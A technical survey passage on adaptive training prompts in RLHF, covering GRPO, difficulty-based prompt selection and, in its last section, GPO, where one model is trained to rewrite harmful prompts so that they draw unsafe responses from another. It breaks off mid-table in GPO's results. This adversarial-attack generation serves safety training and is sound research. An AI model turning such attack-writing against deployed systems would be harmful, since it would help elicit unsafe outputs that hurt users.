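# Adaptive Training Prompts in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

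## Why the choice of training prompts matters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. Developers apply it after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. In RLHF, the model receives prompts (questions, instructions, openings of conversations) and writes responses, each of which gets a numerical score. Training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The prompts usually come from a list that the developers put together beforehand and don't change during training.

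Adaptive training prompts are an alternative to a fixed list of prompts. An adaptive system measures how the current model performs and changes the prompts accordingly. It may select the most useful prompts, rewrite old ones to make them harder, or have a second language model write new ones. The mathematics of RLHF shows that the mix of prompts makes no difference under ideal conditions, so the case for adaptive prompts depends on the ways in which real training falls short of those conditions.

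### The RLHF objective

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example responses. In the second phase, the fine-tuned model writes pairs of responses to a set of prompts, and human labellers mark the response they prefer in each pair. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. In the last phase, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its responses score well.

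Getting from comparisons to numbers requires an assumption about how people choose. The most popular one is the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has some hidden reward $r(x,y)$. The probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Training the reward model means finding the rewards under which the labellers' actual choices are most probable.

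The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt therefore leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so comparison data cannot determine the absolute level of reward on a prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove this and also show that such a shift does not change the best solution of the final training phase. The shift is therefore harmless in ordinary RLHF, but it can mislead a system that compares prompts with one another, because a lower score on one prompt than on another does not necessarily mean that the model handles it worse.

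Call the language model in the last phase the solver. Its training objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ is the solver's probability distribution over responses to $x$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the prompt distribution, which gives the probability of each prompt appearing in training. The first term is the expected reward. The second penalizes the solver for moving away from a reference model, normally the fine-tuned model from the first phase. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the solver's probability distribution has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the solver to the kinds of responses that the reward model scores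 accurately and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which has the same objective but uses no separate reward model or reinforcement-learning loop. It trains the solver on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

### When the mix of prompts makes no difference

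The outer expectation in the objective is just a weighted sum over prompts. Write $p(x)$ for the probability of prompt $x$ and $J_x$ for everything inside the large brackets, and the objective becomes $\sum_x p(x)\,J_x$. Each $J_x$ involves only the solver's behaviour on that one prompt. A solver that could set its behaviour on every prompt independently would therefore maximise each $J_x$ separately, and the weight $p(x)$ would stretch or shrink the corresponding hill without moving its peak. Rafailov and colleagues derive where the peak lies:

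$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best solver's probability for each response to a prompt $x$ is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with reward, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to 1. This formula doesn't depend on the prompt's frequency $p(x)$ or on any other prompt. Doubling a prompt's frequency therefore doesn't change the best solver, as long as the frequency was above zero. A prompt that never comes up has no term in the objective, so the objective doesn't constrain how the solver responds to it.

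This separability holds if the policy is flexible enough to be treated as an arbitrary function, a condition that *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) states explicitly. A neural network doesn't quite meet this condition, because it uses the same parameters to respond to every prompt.

A toy case shows how much the condition can matter. Suppose there are two prompts, one harmful and one harmless, and the solver must refuse both with the same probability $q$. Refusing the harmful prompt or answering the harmless one earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. The reference model refuses half the time, and $\beta$ is 0.5. If the harmful prompt makes up a share $w$ of training, the best refusal probability is $q = \sigma((2w-1)/\beta)$. The solver therefore refuses about 77% of the time when 80% of the training prompts are harmful, and about 23% of the time when 20%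 are. An unrestricted solver would refuse the harmful prompt about 88% of the time and the harmless one about 12%, whatever the mix. Large language models are not unrestricted either, but they are far more flexible than this solver, so limited capacity presumably affects them much less.

### Limited training, limited coverage and spillover

Compute is probably a more pressing limit than capacity. The formula for $\pi^*$ describes where training would end if it ran forever, but training takes a lot of compute because the solver has to write responses, called rollouts, in order to learn from them. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which reports on a mathematics model from the company DeepSeek, used about 144,000 questions and 64 rollouts per question, so a single pass over the questions would take more than nine million rollouts. A run that stops early leaves the solver short of the optimum, and its progress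 on each kind of prompt depends on how the rollouts were divided among the prompts.

In *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) argue that fixed prompt sets treat all prompts alike, although a prompt's usefulness changes as the solver improves, and that learning stops once the solver has learned all it can from the set. Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, worry mainly about coverage. They argue that the solver may do badly in situations that users will create but the training set misses, and that prompts written by people or by fixed rules can't be relied on to track the solver's current weaknesses. Both groups offer these points as arguments to motivate their own systems, not as measured results.

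*DeepSeekMath* provides some evidence that learning from one set of prompts carries over to others. Its reinforcement-learning stage used only questions related to two English-language collections, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). Its developers deliberately left out all other questions to test the model on benchmarks with no training data in this stage. The model improved on every benchmark they ran, including the Chinese ones. Such transfer could make the choice of prompts matter more or less. If training on one prompt changes behaviour on others, a well-chosen prompt is worth more than its own reward suggests. But a solver that carries its learning over to unseen prompts also has less need for a training set that contains every case. The transfer here was only within mathematics, so it is weak evidence about whether, for example, training on coding requests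 improves the handling of medical ones.

### Prompts that give no signal

The simplest reason the choice of prompts matters is that the training algorithms get no learning signal from some prompts, however many rollouts the solver generates for them.

The clearest case is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. Reinforcement learning needs a baseline, some notion of how well the solver would normally do, against which to call a response good or bad. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, trains a second network to supply one, and that network is typically about as large as the solver. GRPO dispenses with it. The solver writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, and the group's own average serves as the baseline. The advantage of response $i$ is

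$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of responses with a negative one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, stresses that this advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with the other responses to the same prompt. If all the responses are equally good, their advantages are all zero.

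Take four rollouts on a problem with a checkable answer, where a correct response earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0:

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

In the first two rows, the formula gives zero divided by zero, but implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, so the result is zero. Prompts that the solver always gets right or always gets wrong are therefore equally useless. When results are mixed, every rollout carries information, and a lone success on a hard problem is reinforced especially strongly.

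In the original GRPO, the KL penalty is in the loss, outside the advantage, so a group with equal rewards can still move the solver back towards the reference model. That update contains no information about which responses are better. *DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement-learning system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the KL penalty, so the gradient on such a prompt is exactly zero.

If the solver succeeds on a prompt with probability $s$, and the rollouts are independent, all $G$ of them have the same outcome with probability $s^G + (1-s)^G$. For four rollouts, that is 12.5% at $s = 0.5$, 66% at $s = 0.9$ and 96% at $s = 0.99$. Sixteen rollouts lower the last two figures to about 19% and 85%, but take more compute. The problem therefore gets worse as training succeeds. *DAPO* reports that the share of prompts with only correct responses rose steadily during training, so fewer and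 fewer prompts in each batch contributed to learning. Its remedy was to keep sampling prompts, discarding those with all-correct or all-wrong groups, until the batch was full. Adding this step to a system that already had the paper's other improvements raised its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%. This was the largest gain from any single step, but it doesn't show what the step would do alone, because the techniques were added one after another. *RePO* (2025) notes that ties arise not only from very easy and very hard tasks but also when a solver's responses have become too similar.

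Exact ties occur mostly with right-or-wrong scoring, because a reward model returns decimals and will rarely give four different responses the same score. Near-ties raise a different problem, since dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how large the differences were. Rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 give advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and so do rewards of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69. The differences in the second group may be only noise in the reward model, but they affect the solver's training just as strongly.

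### Three rules for generating tasks

Discarding useless prompts is one thing, and deciding which new ones to create is another. The main ideas here come from unsupervised environment design, a line of research on agents in simulated worlds that Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, started. In their setting the developer specifies an environment but leaves some features open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and an algorithm fills in those features to produce training tasks for the agent. They compare three rules for doing so, each of which matches a classical principle for decisions under ignorance:

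- Random choice draws tasks uniformly, with no regard to the agent. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, express it as a teacher that gets the same payoff from every task.
- Minimising the agent's reward means seeking the tasks on which it currently scores lowest.
- Maximising regret means seeking the tasks with the largest difference between the best achievable reward and the agent's expected reward.

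Some invented numbers, on a scale from 0 to 1, make the contrast plain:

| Task | Agent's expected reward | Best achievable reward | Regret | Rank by lowest reward | Rank by highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 3 | 2 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Learnable | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2 | 1 |

Random choice is equally likely to pick any of the three tasks. The reward-minimising rule picks the impossible task, from which the agent can learn nothing, while a regret-based rule ranks that task last because no agent could have done better on it.

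The maze experiments of Dennis and colleagues support this. Placing walls at random seldom produced anything like a maze, and an adversary trained to minimise reward had an incentive to wall off the exit. They estimated regret by training a second agent alongside the first and subtracting the first agent's average score from the second agent's best. On a hand-designed test labyrinth, agents trained with the regret-based method succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for reward minimisation and none for random placement. On a harder maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. These percentages are rough because they are averages over five training runs with ten trials each, but the order is as expected.

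Regret is hard to measure because nobody knows the best achievable reward, and Jiang and colleagues point out that any estimate can go wrong. In their car-racing experiments, the two-agent estimate often led to simple tracks that happened to suit the second agent. They did better by generating tracks at random and replaying those with high estimated regret. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) also made small random edits to high-regret tasks, on the assumption that a slightly altered version of a useful task is probably useful too. Their agents solved nearly all of the test mazes, compared with under 80% for selection without editing. In theory, these methods guarantee that the agent's worst-case regret is as small as possible if the game between task generator and agent settles into an equilibrium, but Dennis and colleagues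 acknowledge that training may not reach one.

A prompt can also have high regret without being learnable. If a problem has a correct solution that the solver never finds, its regret is maximal, but every rollout scores zero, so every advantage in the group is zero. A prompt is useful for this kind of training only if a better response exists and the solver sometimes produces it. Estimating regret from the spread of the solver's own rollouts gives the unsolved problem a value of zero, which is wrong as an estimate of regret but useful as a guide to what the solver can currently learn from.

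Researchers applied both competing rules to language models in 2024. Zheng and colleagues train a prompt writer to minimise the solver's reward, with a bonus for variety. Ye and colleagues use regret instead, objecting that reward minimisation may produce tasks that no one can learn. This objection is strong for general prompts, especially because reward levels in the Bradley-Terry model are arbitrary, so a prompt can score low simply because the reward model assigns low numbers to every response to it. Regret avoids this problem because it is a difference between rewards on the same prompt, so the arbitrary part cancels. But the experiments of Zheng and colleagues concern safety, where the reward is the probability that a classifier finds the response safe. The solver can nearly always refuse, so the best achievable reward is high on almost every prompt. When the best achievable reward is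 the same for every prompt, the prompt with the lowest reward also has the highest regret, and the two rules pick the same prompts.

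## Selecting prompts from a fixed pool by estimated difficulty

The simplest adaptive systems keep the developers' list of prompts and change only how often each one is used, favouring prompts that the current solver sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Nearly all of this work uses verifiable rewards, which are 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, so a prompt's difficulty can be measured by the solver's success probability $s$.

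A prompt's rollouts are wasted when they all earn the same reward. With eight rollouts per prompt, a typical number, the chance of this is $s^8 + (1-s)^8$, where $s$ is the solver's success rate on the prompt. That chance is about 0.8% at $s = 0.5$, 43% at $s = 0.9$ and 66% at $s = 0.95$.

### Filtering by pass rate

*DAPO* discards a group of rollouts only if all of them are correct or all are wrong. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tests stricter filters. The solver writes 16 rollouts for a prompt, and the prompt enters the training batch only if its pass rate, the share of rollouts that are correct, lies between two thresholds, such as 0.3 and 0.7. Otherwise the system discards the rollouts and tries another prompt, until the batch has 16 prompts. Since the pass rate comes from the current solver, the selected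 problems get harder as the solver improves.

Their theoretical argument concerns the distance between the initial solver and the best solver for a given prompt. They claim that

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{init}}\,\|\,\pi^*\big) \;\ge\; \frac{s(1-s)}{2\beta^2},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The right-hand side is zero at $s = 0$ and $s = 1$ and largest at $s = 0.5$, so prompts of medium difficulty would have the most to teach. But the inequality is really an approximation that works when $\beta$ is large. At $\beta = 1$ and $s = 0.9$, the divergence is about 0.035, which is below the supposed minimum of 0.045. At $\beta = 0.1$, the divergence peaks at a success rate of about 10%, not 50%. (Their more general version, for rewards with several levels, does include an error term.) The theory explains why prompts at the two extremes are useless, but the case for aiming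 at the middle is mainly empirical. *VCRL* (2025), a related method, ranks prompts by the variance of the rewards within a group, which for right-or-wrong rewards is again $s(1-s)$.

The main experiment used a model with 3 billion parameters from Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Pass rates kept | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
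| All (no filter) | 26.3 |
| Above 0 and below 1 | 27.3 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9 |
| Above 0 only | 24.9 |
| Below 1 only | 24.2 |

On a 7-billion-parameter model, the filter from 0.3 to 0.7 raised the average from 39.6% to 41.8%. The differences among the tighter filters are too small to matter. A single question on AIME, one of the five benchmarks, changes the AIME score by 3.3 points and the five-benchmark average by about 0.7 points.

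The last two rows are odd. Removing only the prompts that the solver always fails gave a worse result than no filter at all, even though those prompts carry no signal. Bae and colleagues think that training needs a balance between reinforcing good responses and penalising bad ones, though noise may also explain part of the result. They also compared filters that fix each prompt's difficulty before training starts. These scored between 26.3% and 28.4%, so measuring difficulty against the current solver seems to help.

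Filtering saves updates but not necessarily rollouts. The filtered runs overtook ordinary GRPO's best result in fewer updates, in one case less than half as many, but the tightest filter needed so many extra rollouts to fill a batch that its total training time went up. Sampling noise makes this worse. Even if a prompt's true success probability is exactly 50%, 16 rollouts contain seven, eight or nine correct responses only 55% of the time, so the filter from 0.4 to 0.6 rejects almost half of the prompts it is meant to keep.

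### Predicting difficulty before the rollouts

A system that could predict a prompt's pass rate could avoid generating rollouts that it would then discard. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Act Only When It Pays*, found that prompts that give zero advantage in one pass over the data are more likely to do so in later passes. Their method, GRESO, uses this history to skip prompts that will probably be uninformative, before the solver generates any rollouts for them.

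GRESO mainly avoids bad prompts. MoPPS, the method in *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025), tries to find good ones by keeping a running estimate of every prompt's success probability. The estimate is a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability, with one parameter $a$ that counts successes and another, $b$, that counts failures. Both start at 1. When the solver gets $c$ of $k$ rollouts right, the parameters become

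$$a \leftarrow \lambda a + (1-\lambda) + c, \qquad b \leftarrow \lambda b + (1-\lambda) + (k - c).$$

The factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, makes old results count for less. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and six successes in eight rollouts, a new prompt gets $a = 7$ and $b = 3$, an estimated success rate of 70%. MoPPS then draws a random value from each prompt's distribution and selects the prompts whose values are closest to 50%. Prompts with little history have wide distributions, so they are sometimes selected even if their average is far from 50%. MoPPS uses only rollouts that the solver generates for training anyway.

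MoPPS keeps $\lambda$ fixed, so old results lose weight at the same rate however much the solver has changed. *Kalman Meets Curriculum* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness with KGPS, which uses a Kalman filter to track difficulty as it changes. The Kalman filter is an engineering method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements.

### How KGPS works

KGPS represents a prompt's difficulty by the log-odds of success, $\psi = \log\frac{s}{1-s}$, where $s$ is the success rate. This is 0 at a success rate of 50% and about 2.9 at 95%. It is unbounded, which suits the normal distributions that a Kalman filter uses. For each prompt, the system stores an estimate $\hat\psi$ and a variance $P$ that measures the estimate's uncertainty. The initial estimates come from a single pass through the whole pool, with no selection, and $P$ starts at 1.

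After each training update, KGPS increases the variance of every prompt in the pool, including those that the solver has not seen for a while:

$$P \leftarrow P + Q_t, \qquad Q_t = \gamma\,\|\theta_t - \theta_{t-1}\|.$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the solver's parameters at step $t$, so a bigger change to them produces more uncertainty about what the solver can now do. The experiments use $\gamma = 0.1$.

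If the solver has just attempted the prompt, KGPS also corrects the estimate. With an observed success rate $\hat s$ over $k$ rollouts, the correction is

$$K = \frac{P}{P + R}, \qquad \hat\psi \leftarrow \hat\psi + K\left(\log\frac{\hat s}{1-\hat s} - \hat\psi\right), \qquad P \leftarrow (1-K)P.$$

$R$ is the noise in the observation, approximately $1/(k\,s(1-s))$, using the current estimate for $s$. Suppose the current estimate is 50%, so that $\hat\psi = 0$, and the variance has grown to 1.1. With eight rollouts, $R$ is 0.5 and $K$ is about 0.69. If the solver gets six of the eight right, the observed log-odds are 1.10 and the new estimate is 0.76, or a success rate of 68%. The variance falls to 0.34. If the solver gets every rollout right or every rollout wrong, the observed log-odds are infinite, so an implementation has to keep the observed rate strictly between 0 and 1.

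KGPS scores every prompt by the utility $s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the success rate, and trains on the highest scorers. It averages the utility over the prompt's whole distribution instead of using only the best estimate of $s$, which is supposed to bring neglected prompts back. A prompt with an estimated success rate of 95% has a utility of about 0.05 if that estimate is certain. The average rises to 0.06 with a variance of 1 and to 0.08 with a variance of 4, because there is then a fair chance that the prompt is of medium difficulty.

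Uncertainty can lower a prompt's score, and it can raise the score only up to a limit. Zhu and colleagues wrongly claim that it always raises the score and keeps raising it until the system selects the prompt again. At an estimate of 50%, the utility is already at its maximum of 0.25, and a variance of 1 lowers the average to about 0.21. The score of the 95% prompt stops rising at around 0.08, however large the variance gets, so KGPS will return to that prompt only if the pool doesn't contain a full batch of higher-scoring ones. Averaging still seems to help. In their ablation with the smallest model, removing it lowered accuracy from 73.8% to 72.7%. Replacing the changing $Q_t$ with a constant lowered accuracy by a similar amount, 1.2 points.

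### Accuracy and rollout savings

Zhu and colleagues trained four models on the MATH dataset with eight rollouts per prompt and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks, averaging over 16 attempts per question. The dynamic sampling method in the table is from *DAPO*, and every other method used 296,000 rollouts.

| Model | Uniform sampling | GRESO | MoPPS | KGPS | Dynamic sampling | Rollouts for dynamic sampling |
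|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 29.1 | 28.9 | 30.0 | 31.7 | 30.7 | 1,024,000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.9 | 49.7 | 50.1 | 51.7 | 50.8 | 2,310,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.9 | 55.7 | 56.3 | 62.2 | 61.3 | 1,819,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.1 | 47.5 | 48.2 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 1,744,000 |

KGPS matched or slightly beat dynamic sampling with 71% to 87% fewer rollouts, which cut training time on the 4-billion-parameter model from 48 hours to 17. It used as many rollouts as random selection but produced a better model. It also beat random selection on an arithmetic puzzle when the solver was trained with PPO instead of GRPO, so the benefit doesn't depend on GRPO's group-based advantages.

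KGPS's predictions of the success rate were off by about 0.15 on average, against about 0.40 for MoPPS. An error of 0.15 is close to the best possible for medium prompts, because when the true success rate is 50%, chance alone makes the rate observed over eight rollouts differ from it by 0.14 on average. KGPS's developers also ran the competing methods, so the size of its lead needs independent confirmation. Two of the three worked examples they offer as signs of better reasoning are unconvincing. In one, every method solved the problem, but only the KGPS-trained model put the answer in the required format. In the other, the answer depended on whether the AM radio band ends at 1600 or 1605 kHz.

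### Treating easy and hard prompts differently

In *DARE*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) used selection alone to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model, comparing several difficulty estimators that all aimed at a success rate of 50%. Most of the estimators sped up training, and the more accurate ones tended to speed it up more. But they raised final accuracy only slightly. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it was 67.4% with random selection and between 67.9% and 69.8% with the estimators. One estimator, which asked the solver to guess its own chance of success, tied for the best final score even though the prompts it selected were about as far from the 50% target as randomly chosen ones.

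This seems hard to reconcile with the large gains in the KGPS experiments. Part of the explanation may be that the experiments used a fixed budget of 296,000 rollouts, so a method that learns faster can do better even if random selection would eventually catch up.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that a system should also change how the solver trains on each prompt. Their system, DARE, estimates difficulty from stored responses. It weights each response by the current solver's probability of writing it divided by the earlier solver's probability, with limits on extreme values. Suppose two stored responses are correct and two are wrong. The unweighted failure rate is 50%, but if the correct responses have weight 1.5 and the wrong ones 0.5, the weighted rate is 25%. The weighted rate is lower because the current solver is more likely than the earlier one to write the correct responses and less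 likely to write the wrong ones.

DARE then sorts the prompts into three groups:

| Estimated failure rate | Rollouts | Change to training |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 4 | Small penalty for longer correct responses |
| 30% to 80% | 8 | None |
| Above 80% | 16 | Hints from an earlier successful response in the extra rollouts, if one exists; small bonus for longer incorrect responses |

The length terms create reward differences in groups whose rewards would otherwise be identical, so these groups give a training signal again, but only about length. Although the bonus is at most 0.0001, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can turn it into full-sized advantages. When every response in a group is wrong, DARE may therefore push the solver quite strongly towards longer wrong responses.

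The full DARE system raised MATH-500 accuracy from 67.4% to 72.6% and shortened the average response by 4%, although responses to the hardest problems became 12% longer. Average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks rose from 45.2% to 50.8%. Adding only difficulty-based selection to GRPO gave an average of 48.3%, compared with 48.5% for only the penalty on easy prompts and 48.7% for only the bonus on hard prompts. DARE also gained about two points on two coding benchmarks. All these results are from models with 1.5 billion parameters. The ablation for a 7-billion-parameter model shows larger gains, but its baseline scores are identical to the smaller model's, which suggests a copying error.

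DARE draws prompts with probability proportional to $[d(1-d)]^{50}$, where $d$ is the estimated failure rate. A prompt at $d = 0.3$ is therefore about 6,000 times less likely to be drawn than one at $d = 0.5$, and a prompt at $d = 0.8$ is billions of times less likely. This seems inconsistent with Zhou and colleagues' statement that the rule keeps easy and hard prompts in training. Unless the implementation differs from what the paper describes, the special treatment of hard prompts can hardly ever apply in the full system.

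### Choosing prompts to save preference labels

Active preference learning also selects from a pool, but it tries to save human comparisons, which are expensive to collect. The methods above try to save rollouts instead, because checking a mathematical answer takes very little compute. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew et al., 2024) chooses which prompts and response pairs to send for labelling during DPO training, based on the entropy of the model's predictions and how certain the model already is about which response is better.

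In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das and colleagues (2024) show theoretically that, under the Bradley-Terry model and with a small budget of labels, drawing prompts uniformly can leave the trained model short of the best one by a constant amount. Their algorithm requests labels on the prompts where its preference estimates are most uncertain, and the model's shortfall then shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ for $T$ labels.

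Uncertainty about preferences differs from medium difficulty. A problem with a known answer that the solver gets right half the time is ideal for GRPO but needs no human preference label. A request for advice might produce two competent responses that differ in tone, and a human comparison could then be very informative even though the solver reliably handles the request.

### What a fixed pool cannot supply

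The evidence for difficulty-based selection comes mostly from mathematics, with some from coding, puzzles and geometry. The estimators assume that a response is either right or wrong, but a reward model's score has no natural cut-off for success. Bae and colleagues extend their theory to continuous scores by replacing $s(1-s)$ with reward variance, but their experiments cover only mathematics. Ye and colleagues did test selection with a reward model on general prompts, as an ablation of their system eva.

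Selection also runs out of useful prompts. As the solver improves, more of the pool becomes too easy, and the best remaining prompts may still be poor. Problems the solver always fails stay useless unless learning from other prompts makes them solvable. KGPS tracks each prompt separately, so it cannot use success on one problem to predict success on a similar one. Reweighting the pool also cannot expose a weakness that none of its prompts test, which is why other systems train a second model to write new prompts.

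## Adversarial prompt writers: GPO and later safety games

Zheng and colleagues' Game-theoretical Preference Optimization (GPO) trains two language models against each other. One model, the prompt writer, produces requests that draw unsafe responses from the other, the solver, which learns to respond safely. As the solver improves, old attacks stop working and the writer is rewarded only for new ones, so the prompt distribution shifts toward the solver's current weaknesses.

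### The game and its training loop

Let $\mu$ be the writer's probability distribution over prompts and $\pi$ the solver. GPO's objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\mu}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - R_{\mathrm{div}}(x)\Big].$$

The reward $r(x,y)$ is a safety classifier's estimated probability that the response is safe, and $R_{\mathrm{div}}(x)$ is higher for prompts that differ from earlier ones. The writer can lower the total with prompts that produce unsafe responses or that are new. The solver can't affect $R_{\mathrm{div}}$, so its training is ordinary RLHF on the writer's prompts.

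PPO updates the solver for 200 steps while the writer stays frozen, then updates the writer for 400 steps against the frozen solver, and the cycle repeats. Each model's KL penalty measures its distance from its own version in the previous round, whereas ordinary RLHF uses a fixed reference model. The penalty therefore limits how far a model moves in each round but not overall.

In the experiments, the writer rewrites existing harmful prompts, although the formula implies that it invents them from scratch. Zheng and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 20,000 example rewrites that they produced with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, then gave it 40,000 harmful prompts to rewrite during reinforcement learning.

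### Why the writer needs a diversity reward

Without $R_{\mathrm{div}}$, the writer minimises $\sum_x \mu(x)V(x)$, where $\mu(x)$ is the probability that it produces prompt $x$ and $V(x)$ is the solver's expected reward on that prompt. A weighted average cannot be lower than its smallest entry, so the writer does best by putting all the probability on the prompt with the lowest expected reward. If the solver's expected rewards on three prompts are 0.2, 0.25 and 0.9, using all three equally gives an average of 0.45, while producing only the first gives 0.2. The solver then never sees the second prompt, which exposes nearly as serious a weakness. The KL penalty slows this collapse but does not prevent it.

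Zheng and colleagues analyse a simple remedy, a bonus of $\gamma$ times the entropy of $\mu$, where entropy measures how evenly the writer spreads its probability. The best distribution becomes

$$\mu(x) \propto e^{-V(x)/\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, the three prompts get about 62%, 38% and less than 0.1% of the probability. With $\gamma = 0.5$, they get about 46%, 42% and 11%, so when the bonus is large, many rollouts go to a prompt the solver already handles well.

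The practical system measures similarity between texts instead, and $R_{\mathrm{div}}$ is the average of two terms:

- The SelfBLEU term compares wording. It counts how many sequences of one to five words the new prompt shares with earlier prompts, and the reward is the negative of the average overlap.
- The embedding term compares meaning. A separate model turns each prompt into a vector, and the reward is the negative of the cosine similarity between the new vector and the earlier ones.

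The two terms detect different kinds of repetition, since a paraphrase may share few words with the original but have nearly the same vector. As printed, the embedding term is a sum over all earlier prompts, so it would grow during training until it outweighed the other rewards. An implementation presumably averages it. Even then, the diversity reward can outweigh the safety reward. Its coefficient is 5, so a prompt with an average similarity of 0.35 to earlier prompts gets 2.5 points more than one with 0.85, while the safety reward can vary by only 1.

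### What the convergence theorem covers

A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Writing $J(\pi,\mu)$ for the objective, Zheng and colleagues measure the distance from equilibrium by the Nash gap,

$$\mathrm{NEGap}(\pi,\mu) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi',\mu) - \min_{\mu'} J(\pi,\mu'),$$

which adds together what each player could gain by switching. They prove that after $T$ rounds the gap is at most of order $T^{-1/2}$. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

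The theorem applies to an idealised version of GPO in which both players start from uniform distributions and solve their optimisation problem exactly in every round. It concerns the average of each player's strategies over all rounds. Averaging matters because, in many zero-sum games, the current strategies can circle an equilibrium indefinitely while their averages approach it. The practical algorithm instead starts from fine-tuned models, takes a limited number of PPO steps and keeps only the last solver. Using the average would mean storing the solver from every round and picking one at random for each response.

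The bound is also very loose for language. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the solver's part is $\sqrt{2\log|\mathcal{Y}|/T}$, where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible responses and $T$ is the number of rounds. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and responses of up to 512 tokens, $\log|\mathcal{Y}|$ is about 5,300. The bound therefore stays above 1, the largest possible gap, for more than 10,000 rounds.

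The theorem also gives no reason to prefer adversarial prompts. In the proof, the solver improves on every possible prompt in every round, whatever the prompt writer does. In this ideal case, a uniform distribution over prompts would lead to the same result, so the argument for GPO has to rest on experiments.

### GPO's results

All the models had 7 billion parameters and came from Meta's Llama 2 family. Zheng and colleagues compared GPO with a fine-tuned model that had no reinforcement learning and with standard RLHF on fixed prompts. The standard RLHF model trained for the same total number of steps as GPO. The table shows attack success rates, the percentage of test prompts that drew an unsafe response. The first three test sets contain direct harmful requests, and Salad-Bench contains disguised ones.

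| Training | Anthropic red teaming | BeaverTails | ToxicChat | Salad-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 30.2 | 34.2 | 37.5 | 23.4 |
| RLHF, fixed prompts | 10.9 | 8.3 | 24.1 | 16.7 |
| GPO without diversity reward | 9.3 | 7.8 | 21.9 | 15.4 |
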